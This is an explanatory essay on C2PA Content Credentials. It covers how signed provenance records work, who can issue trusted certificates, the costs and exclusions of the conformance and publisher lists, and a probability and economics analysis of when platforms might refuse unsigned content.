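# When content provenance credentials become a condition of distribution

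## What a content credential is, and when it becomes a gate

Content provenance is a record of what made a digital file, when, and what happened to it afterwards. The best-supported way to record it is the Content Credential, a signed record attached to or linked from an image, video, sound file or document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes the open standard for these records. C2PA formed in 2021 from two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony also sit on its steering committee.

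C2PA designed credentials to inform viewers. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares them to the nutrition label on food. Their use is voluntary, and C2PA's public explainer contrasts them with digital rights management, which restricts what people can do with a file. But nothing in the format prevents a platform from refusing files that lack a credential. The intended readers of C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) include platform operators who want to verify incoming files, "possibly to enforce policy decisions".

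### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Credentials rest on three tools that are much older than C2PA. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches. SHA-256, the function C2PA recommends, gives a 256-bit number whether the file is a thumbnail or a two-hour film.

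A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter a picture and compute a new hash. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer holds two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced this signature for this hash, without learning the private key.

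A public key is only a number, so a checker uses a certificate to find out whose it is. In the certificate, an organisation called a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to a particular party, and signs the statement with its own key. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank. C2PA (2025) adopted this system but keeps its own trust list of acceptable authorities, separate from the one for browsers. Certificates expire, so signing tools can also attach a time-stamp, which is a signed statement of the time from a trusted clock. A checker can then confirm years later that the certificate was in force when the signer used it.

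### One photograph, from camera to upload

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture with Google's Pixel 10, the first smartphone whose built-in camera app attaches credentials to its photos. The app writes a set of statements, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. In the specification's worked example, these include the camera and its location, a thumbnail, and a hash of the image. The app lists the assertions in a single claim, signs the claim, and writes the assertions, claim and signature into the JPEG file.

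*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the safeguards behind that signature. A security chip generates and stores the private key, so neither the owner nor a malicious app can easily copy it. Google's certificate authority issues a certificate only after it receives attestation, which is hardware-backed proof that the phone is genuine, that it started up in an approved version of Android, and that the requesting app is registered. Google doesn't require a user account. Each key signs only one photo, so nobody can link two photos by comparing their keys. The phone also keeps its own protected clock and can time-stamp photos offline.

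The photographer sends the file to a newspaper, where the picture desk crops it and darkens the corners. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches them. C2PA's implementation guidance uses this example. The desk's editing program adds a second record, which begins with an "opened" action that points to the original photo as its parent, followed by the crop and the darkening. The new record contains a hash of the new pixels and a hash of the camera's record, so that nobody can rewrite the earlier record undetected (Katz, 2026, *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*). The editing program signs the result with its own key.

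The published file no longer contains the original pixels, so a later checker cannot test the camera's hash against them. The checker has to rely on the editing program's note, made when the desk opened the file, that the camera's record was valid and matched the picture. Anyone who relies on the camera's signature is therefore also relying on the editing program's signature.

Next the newspaper posts the picture to a social network. If the file arrives intact, a checker recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, follows the certificate back to an authority on the trust list, and looks at the time-stamp. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives three possible results. "Valid" means the record and the picture are intact, though the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. "No Content Credentials found" covers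 both a file that never had a record and a file that lost one on the way. The check can also fail outright, and Google Photos displays an error when somebody has altered a picture without properly updating the record.

Images often lose their credentials on the way to readers. Social networks routinely shrink and recompress pictures, which changes the underlying data even when no viewer could see a difference, and many discard the record along with other metadata. LinkedIn reads the credential and shows readers a small "cr" pin. But according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, the copy of the image that LinkedIn displays no longer contains the record, so a reader who saves that copy cannot repeat the check.

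### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the picture is true. A staged photograph can carry a valid credential, and so can a real photograph of last year's riot that somebody later posts as today's. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a viewer has as much reason to believe the content as to believe the signer.

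Under C2PA's current rules, the signer is a device or a program. The Pixel photograph's credential shows that a genuine copy of Google's camera app made it, but not who was holding the phone. A newspaper that wants its own name in the record needs a second certificate and a separate signed statement, called an identity assertion, which a different group specifies.

A valid record can also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture in a program that ignores credentials and then opens it in one that signs, no entry lists the crop. C2PA holds that the later signer implicitly vouches for it. Until redaction tools improve, IPTC advises publishers to strip every earlier record before publication and sign afresh, because the earlier entries can expose a source's location. The published credential is then valid but omits everything that happened before the picture reached the newsroom.

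### Watermarks, fingerprints and AI marks

People often confuse credentials with watermarks. A watermark is a faint pattern that a program writes into the pixels or sound. Because it is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot, whereas an attached record such as a credential is lost. A watermark holds very little data, often just an identifier, and a capable attacker can sometimes remove or fake it.

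A fingerprint is a value that a program computes from the general look or sound of the content, without adding anything to the file. The program then searches a database for a match. A resized copy gives nearly the same fingerprint, whereas any change to a file stops its cryptographic hash from matching. Near-matches can be wrong, and C2PA recommends that a person review the search results.

Watermarks and fingerprints can both reunite a stripped file with its credential if somebody stored a copy of the credential beforehand. Young and colleagues think that a signed record with a watermark pointing back to it can support high-confidence checks, but that fingerprints cannot and are better left to manual investigation.

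An AI mark is a machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content. It can be a watermark, such as SynthID, which is in over 100 billion images and videos according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. It can also be an entry in a Content Credential's source-type field. C2PA lists separate values for wholly generated media, existing material enhanced with AI, and composites with at least one generated element.

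So one file format serves two purposes, and they create opposite incentives. A photographer wants to keep the credential that authenticates a camera photograph, while a deceiver wants to remove the mark that identifies an image as AI-generated. If both files lose their credentials, the checker receives the real photograph and the fake alike as unsigned content, which means content without a valid credential from a signer the checker accepts.

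### Labels, penalties and gates

How a checker uses its result matters more than the result itself. A label informs viewers without affecting how the content circulates. Meta, for instance, plans to add labels on Instagram to camera-captured pictures that have credentials. C2PA advises designers to show a light visual indicator first, with more detail for those who want it.

A penalty is a warning, a lower ranking or lost revenue for content that still circulates. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* reported one such rule on X, days after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Accounts that post AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, according to Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026). X finds the posts through Community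 Notes, which are corrections that users write, or through AI metadata in the file, which a poster can strip before uploading.

A gate is a rule under which a checker refuses content that lacks the required credential or mark. The clearest case in Young and colleagues' survey of legislation applies to AI systems rather than individual pieces of content. From January 2027, California will forbid platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering a system that does not embed lasting disclosures in its output. An upload form that rejected photographs without a credential would be a gate on content itself. Ranking makes it harder to distinguish a penalty from a gate, since a post that a platform demotes far enough reaches almost nobody.

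### Three different demands

Proposals to require "provenance" can mean different things. The mildest require that AI output be marked. The EU's AI Act places this duty on companies that provide generative systems, so a person who photographs a street with an old camera doesn't have to do anything. But no checker can enforce the requirement from the file alone, because an unmarked picture may be a real photograph or a generated image whose mark somebody removed. That is a good reason for lawmakers to put the duty on the companies that provide the generators, as California has.

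A much broader rule would require all content to carry a record of origin. Checking is then easy, because a missing record is enough reason to refuse the content, but everyone who makes content has to supply a record. Google has moved some way towards this approach, though only for labelling. Lynch and Hanna describe its aim as sorting media by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than by whether they are AI-generated. California will require makers of cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state from 2028 to give users the option of including such a record. That will increase the supply of signed photographs without obliging anyone to look for them.

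The third demand is that the publisher be identified. C2PA's core standard leaves out human and organisational identity, partly to protect privacy, so a gate that requires it would need the extra certificate described above and someone to decide who qualifies. IPTC already decides this for news organisations through its Verified News Publishers List, but says it does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

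### Five questions for any requirement

How much a requirement changes in practice depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who checks? It may be a platform, a mailbox provider or an operating system, and what counts is whether people have another route to their audience. The checker may also help to write the rules. TikTok, which scans uploads for AI marks, joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. Google sits on the same committee, issues certificates, sells phones that sign, and reads credentials in its Gemini app.

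2. What share already complies? A checker that refuses unsigned content turns away its own users, so refusal becomes cheaper as signing spreads. Leica, Sony, Canon and Google sell devices that sign photographs. Apple, as of August 2026, had not committed to the standard, Katz notes, so a gate on camera credentials would for now shut out pictures straight from an iPhone. Among AI companies, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials, while Midjourney does not.

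3. What does the credential cost? The standard is royalty-free, and a Pixel owner pays nothing beyond the phone. A publisher's identity certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to lie in fitting signing into newsroom systems. For some people the real price is a newer device, an approved app or the disclosure of a name.

4. What happens to those without one? The answer may be a label, a penalty or a gate. It also matters whether people learn why a checker turned them away, whether they can appeal, and whether the rule makes any allowance for a record that disappeared in transit through no fault of the sender.

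5. Is there a way round? Some ways are open and legitimate, such as another site, or a setting that lets the recipient proceed anyway. Others are evasions: a forged credential, or a signing camera pointed at a fake on a screen. If anyone can get past by clicking through a warning, the requirement is closer to a label than a gate. If only a forger can, the rule stops honest people who have no credential and lets through the ones it was meant to catch.

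## Who can issue a credential that others will trust

Anyone can write a Content Credential, but far fewer people can issue one that a checker will accept. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the C2PA standard, gives away software for writing credentials, and a programmer can make the key and certificate on a laptop in minutes. But C2PA decides which certificate authorities to recognize, and those authorities may issue signing certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's evaluation.

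### Well-formed, valid and trusted

Two programmers who sell a small photo-editing app want it to sign pictures. They add the free software, set up their own certificate authority, use it to issue themselves a certificate, and sign a test picture. Developers loosely call this self-signing. A checker can place the resulting record in one of three states.

The lowest state is "well-formed", which means the record follows the structure set by the standard, so software can read it. The next states are "valid" and then "trusted", and only a trusted record needs a certificate that leads back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. The programmers' record is valid but not trusted.

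Programmers who issue their own signing certificate can produce a signature that is mathematically as strong as one from a Pixel phone. But they choose the name on the certificate, and could just as easily enter "Leica". C2PA's specification bases trust on the identity of the signer behind the key, and only the programmers have vouched for theirs. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's public Verify site displays the certificate owner's name and the time of signing for signers it knows, and a notice for everyone else.

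### The easy route that closed in 2026

Until the end of 2025 the programmers could have solved this problem cheaply. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* recommended an ordinary email-signing certificate as usually the simplest and least expensive option, and some authorities sold them through a "Buy" button. The developer then asked C2PA by email to add the certificate to an interim list. The Initiative's *Verify tool known certificate list* explained that any publicly available app could apply and that C2PA reviewed each request.

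Dom Guinard, a product director at the certificate authority SSL.com, said in Digimarc's recorded webinar *Beyond the spec* that the interim list was fairly easy to get on. Critics complained that a signer could pretend to be a different tool or organisation. Guinard's employer sells certificates under the stricter system that followed, but the published instructions support his account of the interim list.

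C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Signers already on it can keep signing until their certificates expire. C2PA will always count anything they sign before then as valid, but only under what it calls the legacy trust model, and according to C2PA's *FAQs* a checker may ignore the interim list. One checker may therefore trust pictures that a newspaper signed properly in 2024 while another does not. This matters little while credentials serve only as labels, but a distributor that required credentials and checked only the new list would treat the newspaper's 2024 archive as unsigned.

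### The route through the Conformance Program

C2PA opened its Conformance Program in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes the steps.

The two programmers first fill in an expression of interest. They then sign a legal agreement with C2PA, which has separate templates for certificate authorities, for products that sign and for products that check. Next they submit evidence that the app writes its records correctly, along with a completed security template. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the security template covers the company, the app, the outside systems it relies on, how it generates and stores keys, and what protects it against misuse. C2PA's staff review the answers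 and raise questions.

If the app passes, C2PA adds it to a public Conforming Products List and sends the programmers a conformance letter. They submit the letter and their public key to an authority on the Trust List. SSL.com, for example, checks the company's business registration, operating status and contact details, and validates the app itself before issuing the certificate. Pictures that the app then signs are recognized as trusted.

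It is less clear how much this evaluation proves. Scott Perry, who administers the programme, presented it shortly before launch to Trust over IP, a group that works on the governance of digital identity. According to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), applicants would at first simply declare that they met the requirements. "We don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable," Perry said. Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, scheduled independent assessment for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. At the start, C2PA's staff were therefore reviewing what applicants wrote about their own products. This costs the two programmers less than an independent audit would, but an audit would give a checker better grounds for trust.

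A developer can also avoid the evaluation by using a signing service. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) describes one run by the certificate authority DigiCert, which receives a picture from the app, signs it on the developer's behalf and returns it with a credential. Shanley works for DigiCert and so has a reason to stress how hard it is for a company to run its own signing service. The drawbacks for a small developer are that the certificate identifies the signing service and that the user's picture has to leave the device.

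### Who is on the lists

C2PA introduced the Trust List in version 2.0 of its standard, in January 2024. The list was internal and unofficial for more than a year, as C2PA acknowledges, until the Conformance Program took it over. The list contains only certificate authorities, and any authority that meets C2PA's published certificate policy can join. C2PA keeps a second list for the authorities that issue certificates to time-stamping services.

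At least four companies are on the Trust List: Google, DigiCert, SSL.com and Tauth Labs, which announced its admission in January 2026. SSL.com did not begin issuing certificates for commercial use until February 2026, according to *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, a month after the interim list closed. The Conforming Products List was still empty in July 2025, but by September Google's Pixel Camera had passed at the highest level available. Anyone can search the current entries on C2PA's Conformance Explorer site.

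Products that have not passed also may not use the "cr" mark, and C2PA intends to enforce this rule, according to Trust over IP's *2025-07-09 GATF Meeting Notes* (2025). An AI tool wrote these minutes from a transcript.

### Assurance levels

Every conforming product has an assurance level, which indicates how confident a checker can be that the product signs only what it is supposed to sign. Level 1 leaves the developer some freedom in how to protect the signing key. Level 2 requires hardware protection for the key and fresh evidence of the device's condition when the product requests a certificate.

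Google's Pixel Camera supplies that evidence through the attestation described earlier, which also gives Google's certificate authority a record of how recently the phone received its security patches. When Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025, a mobile app could reach Level 2 only on Android, so an iPhone version of the two programmers' app would have had to stay at Level 1. Storing the key on the device is not enough by itself to reach Level 2. DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates* offers camera makers Level 1 certificates for cameras that hold their own keys and sign without a connection.

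A product's level is the highest level its certificates can have, so the same app may receive a Level 2 certificate on one phone and a Level 1 certificate on another. The authority writes the level into each certificate, where any checker can read it. A platform could therefore accept both levels at first and later accept only Level 2, without any change to the standard. People with cheaper or older phones would then lose access even though their app had not changed.

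C2PA planned to have four levels by mid-2026. SSL.com's guide, which mentions a free offer that began in May 2026, still describes two. Lynch and Hanna report that Google is helping C2PA define further levels that rely more heavily on hardware. Google knows the subject well, but it also sells phones with the necessary chips, so it has a commercial interest in what C2PA requires.

### What it costs

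A developer can obtain a certificate without joining C2PA, and each certificate authority sets its own prices. In July 2025 C2PA was considering an application fee and a charge for listing products.

SSL.com offers conforming products one free Level 1 certificate, valid for a year and with 2,500 time-stamps, according to its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. Signatures stay valid after the certificate expires only if they are time-stamped, so the allowance covers about seven lasting signatures a day. That is enough for a test version or a small newsroom, but not for an app with a few thousand users. Only paying customers can get Level 2 certificates, certificates for devices and help with the conformance process.

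Leo Grove, SSL.com's chief executive, announced the offer with a higher allowance of 10,000 time-stamps. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, he argues that stricter requirements exclude small teams, which often cannot justify the cost of the first step. He hopes that credentials will become as common as encryption on the web, which free certificates helped to spread. The offer makes the certificate free, but developers qualify only after passing the evaluation. They still need a registered company, a documented security design and somebody to keep up with changes in the standard.

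### People and organisations can no longer sign

Under earlier versions of the C2PA standard, a program did not have to be on any list to sign on behalf of a person or an organisation. C2PA ended this in version 2.0, which narrowed the term "actor" to exclude humans and organisations. Since then, only hardware or software can sign the core record.

C2PA acknowledges in its Harms Modelling document, which assesses how the standard could hurt people, that the new rule "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals" who want to sign their own records. The document also explains that anyone who doesn't sign their own records loses control over which statements go into them. A community radio station that relies on somebody else's app gets the statements that the app's maker chose, which might include a location the station would prefer to keep private.

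C2PA wrote the assessment with help from WITNESS, a C2PA member and human rights organisation that works with video. Before version 1.0, C2PA held sessions with communities that expected the standard to affect them. According to the document, such consultations were still to come for version 2.0, which introduced the barrier.

### The publisher list as a second route

A news organisation can still put its own name to its work through the identity assertion, a separate signed statement. The Creator Assertions Working Group, part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, specifies it. IPTC maintains the list that checkers use to see which of these names belong to verified news publishers. Suspilne, a Ukrainian news outlet that faces wartime disinformation, uses credentials so that people can check whether a picture attributed to it is its own.

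Under the rules IPTC updated on 2 November 2026, a publisher needs two documents, which it may obtain in either order. IPTC issues a credential confirming that it has verified the publisher, and a certificate authority issues a certificate to the same organisation under a matching name. Five authorities qualify automatically: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. IPTC then adds the certificate to its list. It still accepts the cheaper email and document certificates that C2PA used to accept. The certificate policy does not require IPTC membership, which costs 1,720 or 5,170 euros a year according to IPTC's *Become a Member*.

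Two of the conditions could exclude small or endangered outlets. The authority must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. An outlet in exile, or one that a government refuses to register, may be unable to show this. The publisher also cannot share a certificate. If a vendor signs for several newsrooms with a single certificate, IPTC will not list it, because every newsroom the vendor served would then appear to be verified. The reasoning is sound, but the rule excludes the cheapest arrangement for a newsroom without technical staff. IPTC describes its requirements as potentially restrictive and says it wants to keep numbers manageable during the early rollout.

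IPTC keeps expired certificates on its list so that checkers can still verify old stories, and it removes a certificate only in exceptional cases, such as a mistake.

IPTC's publisher list does not replace C2PA's list because, according to SSL.com, a publisher's signed statement sits inside a C2PA record that needs its own C2PA certificate. A newspaper on IPTC's list therefore still depends on a C2PA-conforming product to sign the record.

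### Who governs the list, and who can appeal

C2PA's steering committee has authority over the Conformance Program, and a task force runs it day to day, with Perry as administrator. C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven organisations on the committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and the image verification company Truepic. C2PA offers three kinds of membership. The fees below come from an earlier version of the agreement published by the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that provides C2PA's legal structure.

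| Membership | How to join | Annual fee | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $27,000 | Seat on the steering committee; any working group |
| General | By application | $5,000 | Any working group |
| Contributor | Open to all | None | Working groups that the committee selects |

Steering and general members also have to join the Linux Foundation, which charges separately. The committee tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs the votes of 75% of its active members. When all eleven are active, a decision needs nine votes, so any three members can block it.

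The rules on appeals have become narrower. The earlier charter allowed written appeals against the committee's decisions, without limiting the grounds. The October 2025 version, in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), allows only steering members to appeal, and only over errors of procedure. They have 30 days to write to the chairperson, who resolves the matter. Companies that apply to the Conformance Program have separate provisions for mediation and dispute resolution in their legal agreements with C2PA.

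The charter gives photographers and readers no right of appeal. They depend on the company that made their camera or app. In 2025, for example, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a security flaw. If C2PA removed a product from its list, the product's users would lose their trusted signatures, but only the maker would have a contract to invoke.

### Who is left out, and C2PA's reply

Some people, such as those who have replaced Android on their phones with a modified version, cannot obtain a trusted signature even if they are willing to pay, because their phones do not pass Google's attestation check. Google chose this restriction, and the hardware does not require it. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* explains that a service can examine the evidence from a phone's hardware directly and apply its own rules, so another authority could accept some modified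 phones if C2PA's policy allowed it.

Open-source programs have a different problem. C2PA's licence lets them use the standard, but C2PA evaluates a particular product and how it protects its key, while anyone may alter and rebuild an open-source program. A project could put its official version through C2PA's evaluation and keep the key on a server, but it could not safely let modified copies use that key, because C2PA would not have evaluated them.

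An older camera cannot sign a picture at capture, but its owner can sign it later with an editing program. SSL.com accepts this practice, though it considers a signature made at capture more authoritative. A distributor that required any credential would accept the picture, while one that required proof of capture would reject it. C2PA expects that its signing tools will not work in pirated software, which affects people who cannot afford a licence. It also warns that some toolmakers may support only newer devices or operating systems, against its advice.

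C2PA replies in the Harms Modelling document that its specifications are "open, global, and opt-in". It also says that free programming libraries exist for many languages and systems, and that it wants to work with toolmakers to make credentials accessible everywhere.

Anyone can read the standard and build on it without paying, and contributor membership is free. But for checkers to accept a tool's credentials, its maker needs a contract, an evaluation and usually a registered company. Someone who takes a photograph with a conforming app gets a trusted signature without applying for anything, so the number of people excluded depends mostly on how many such apps exist and which phones they run on.

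C2PA's claim to be global is weaker. Businesses and news organisations from many countries have joined, including the Katsina Post, a Nigerian newspaper. But the Katsina Post is a contributor member and has no vote on the steering committee, where no organisation from Africa, Latin America or South Asia has a seat.

C2PA can leave signing voluntary, but platforms that check credentials decide what happens to people who do not sign, and therefore whether credentials remain opt-in in practice. C2PA advises readers that creators may have legitimate reasons to avoid credentials and that nobody should dismiss their work for lacking them, but this advice is not binding. The Conformance Program requires products that check credentials to follow the specification, which covers whether they report the right result but not whether they then refuse the file. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity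 and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review completed before the programme could be assessed, raises a similar concern about privacy: the specifications ask for opt-in controls, but a company that builds a product on them could override C2PA's guidance.

C2PA has some leverage because it controls the "cr" mark, which it could withhold from any platform that refuses unsigned content. But a platform can read credentials and reject files without displaying the mark, so the threat would work only on companies that want to show it.

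## What a checker concludes when the credential is missing

A platform usually cannot tell why a photograph has arrived without a credential. It has to rely on what it knows about unsigned photographs in general, above all what share of them come from honest people. That share changes as signing spreads, so the same photograph may seem unremarkable one year and suspicious a few years later.

### The chance that unsigned content is deceptive

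The calculation needs three shares. Let p be the share of all uploads that are deceptive, meaning that somebody passes them off as something they are not. Let f be the share of deceptive uploads that arrive with an accepted credential, and g the share of genuine uploads that do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an unsigned upload is deceptive:

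p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The part before the slash counts deceptive uploads without a credential, and the part in square brackets counts all uploads without one.

Suppose 5% of uploads are deceptive and deceivers manage to sign 10% of theirs. Nobody has good measurements of either share, so these figures only illustrate how the formula behaves. Out of 1,000 uploads, 45 of the 50 deceptive ones have no credential. The table shows what happens as more honest people start signing.

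| Genuine uploads with a credential (g) | Unsigned and deceptive, per 1,000 | Unsigned and genuine, per 1,000 | Chance that an unsigned upload is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 950 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 45 | 475 | 9% |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |

When no honest person signs, a missing credential is useless as a warning, because an upload without one has a 4.5% chance of being deceptive, slightly below the 5% for uploads in general. That chance rises to only 9% when half of genuine uploads have credentials, and it does not pass 50% until about 95% of them do.

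The word "arrive" matters because g depends on transport as well as signing. If every camera signed its pictures but one upload in ten lost its record on the way, g would be only 90%. Refusing all unsigned uploads would then stop 45 deceptive items and 95 genuine ones.

The result also depends heavily on p, the share of uploads that are deceptive. With g at 90%, the chance that an unsigned upload is deceptive is 8% if p is 1%, and 79% if p is 30%. A platform could therefore have reason to distrust unsigned footage of a new war long before it had reason to distrust unsigned holiday pictures.

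An average can also mislead about particular people. In a region where few phones sign, so that only 20% of genuine uploads carry a credential, the chance that an unsigned upload is deceptive is under 6%, with p and f as before. A checker that applied the worldwide figure of 32% would overstate the risk there more than fivefold.

Once unsigned content is treated with suspicion, deceivers also have a reason to obtain signatures, by forging them or by using a signing device on a fake. If they sign 80% of their uploads, only 10 deceptive items per 1,000 uploads remain unsigned, and at g = 90% the chance that an unsigned upload is deceptive falls from 32% to about 9.5%. Refusing unsigned uploads would still turn away 95 genuine ones, but it would stop 10 deceptive ones instead of 45. The platform might not notice the change, since the other 40 would pass its check.

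### When refusal pays

Whether to refuse depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the harm from carrying one deceptive item L, and the harm from refusing one genuine item C. Refusing everything unsigned does more good than harm when

p(1 − f) × L > (1 − p)(1 − g) × C

With the figures in the table, at g = 0 a deceptive item must do about 21 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal before refusal is the better choice. The ratio falls to about 11 at g = 50%, to 2.1 at g = 90% and to 0.2 at g = 99%. If deceivers sign 80% of their uploads, the ratio at g = 90% rises to 9.5.

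Measures milder than refusal become worthwhile earlier. Suppose a warning harms a genuine poster a tenth as much as a refusal would, and prevents half the harm of a deceptive item. A platform that would start refusing unsigned content at g = 90% would have reason to start warning about it at g = 50%. This suggests that penalties will come well before gates, if gates come at all.

The answer also depends on whose losses the platform counts. A platform that refuses a witness's video loses one post, while the witness loses an audience and the public loses evidence. If the platform considers only its own losses, it will undercount C and refuse too early. It may also undercount L, because other people suffer most of the harm from a fake. A fine for carrying fakes would raise L for the platform and make refusal more attractive, even though an unsigned photograph would be no more likely to be false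 than before.

### From marking AI output to signing everything

In July 2026, when the EU's rules on marking AI output were about to take effect, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that signing only AI images is pointless. Anyone who wants an AI image to pass for a photograph can remove its signature, and the image is then unsigned, like nearly every real photograph online. He thinks credentials will help only once a photograph without one is "rare and suspicious". For that to happen, every camera and phone maker would have to sign photographs by default, and every social network would have to keep the credentials. He expects both to need more regulation.

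His starting point is sound. He cites FotoForensics, a website where people upload pictures for analysis. It receives about a dozen signed images a week, or some 600 of the 900,000 it processes in a year, and nearly all the signed ones are AI-generated. People tend to bring doubtful pictures to such a site, so the sample doesn't represent the whole web. But g is clearly close to zero, so a checker can conclude almost nothing from a missing credential.

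"Pointless" goes too far, though. Many people who post AI images aren't trying to hide it and will never strip the metadata from a file, so marks let platforms label their posts. Removing the signed record also leaves any watermark in place. Goedecke's conclusion holds for people who intend to deceive, and they matter most for a gate.

The claim that near-universal signing would make unsigned photographs suspicious is correct, but the share of genuine uploads that carry a credential has to be very high. On the figures above, at 95% an unsigned upload is as likely to be deceptive as genuine. For the chance that it is deceptive to reach nine in ten, the share has to be about 99.5%. Goedecke's two conditions would not be enough to reach that level, because old photographs, scans, screenshots and pictures edited in programs that don't sign would all remain unsigned.

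Platforms would have to preserve the credentials. A signed picture loses its credential when it is sent through Facebook's messages and downloaded again. Credentials add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, a considerable expense for a company that stores billions of pictures. Keeping the credential in a separate file doesn't remove the expense, since somebody still has to store that file.

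Goedecke's forecast that a later law will require signing for all images is the most speculative part. Neither the EU's current duty on AI providers nor California's camera law would bring g near 95% by itself.

The argument also assumes that signatures are hard to fake. Goedecke notes that a checker rejects home-made certificates as untrusted, and that the official trust list held only 26 certificates when he wrote. He concedes that technically skilled people will extract keys from their own devices, but he thinks most users won't bother. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) are less confident. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, they analyse C2PA's security, including a formal check of the core protocols, and find that its specifications fail to meet their own security goals. They advise against relying on credentials for journalism or legal evidence. Krawetz is a long-standing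 critic whose earlier attacks Goedecke discusses. Goedecke's point about skill holds for casual users but is weaker for organised deceivers, because one person who breaks a device can sign fakes for thousands of others, and f then rises quickly.

Despite these weaknesses, the argument shows how a modest rule can lead to a broad one. Lawmakers first require AI companies to mark their output. People who want to deceive others strip the marks and the rule fails to catch them, so the obvious fix is to ask honest people to prove that their pictures are real. That moves the burden from a limited number of companies to everyone who owns a camera.

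Lawmakers and platforms could instead respond to the same failure by using credentials only as positive evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a credential as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent", and recommends combining it with watermarks, logs and contractual warranties. The formula supports that reading at today's signing rates, but the reading would become harder to defend as g rose. C2PA notes that its advice not to dismiss unsigned content may be especially relevant if credentials become widespread. However, a missing credential would also carry the most information then, and platforms would be most tempted to ignore the advice.

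### Why silence can count as the worst answer

Signing could spread without any law if leaving content unsigned had serious enough consequences. Economists worked out the logic in 1981. Sanford Grossman studied sellers who can offer warranties. Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, studied a salesman who can choose what to reveal about his product, and concluded that buyers will expect any information the salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

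In a simple model, sellers have goods worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows the value and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 50 dollars, so every seller with goods worth more than 50 does better by proving it. The remaining goods are worth 25 on average, so sellers above 25 prove their value too, and then those above 12.50. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with worthless goods has no reason to prove their value. Buyers are therefore right to treat silence as the worst case.

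A photographer with a genuine picture is like a seller with good stock. If some genuine pictures come with proof, the rest look slightly less trustworthy, which gives their owners more reason to get proof too. But this effect depends on several conditions, and credentials meet few of them.

The argument requires that every seller have the evidence and that buyers know this. In 1985 Ronald Dye analyzed the case where some sellers have none. If half the sellers in the example cannot prove the value of their goods, buyers value goods offered without proof at about 41 dollars. If nine in ten can prove it, that figure falls to about 24 dollars. A seller with goods worth 90 dollars and no proof loses heavily, although he has hidden nothing. Photographers with older phones would be in the same position, as would those whose credentials a platform had removed.

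The original model also assumes that proof is free. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost. If proof costs every seller 10 dollars, only those with goods worth more than 20 dollars provide it, and buyers pay 10 dollars for the rest. If it costs 50 dollars or more, nobody provides it. A witness who fears that a credential could identify them may have more to lose by attaching one than they would gain from being believed. The most valuable pictures can therefore be among those without credentials, which could not happen in the original model.

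The evidence must also be reliable. In the 1981 models, a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. A credential doesn't rule out lying, because a staged photograph can have a valid credential and a determined forger may be able to obtain one.

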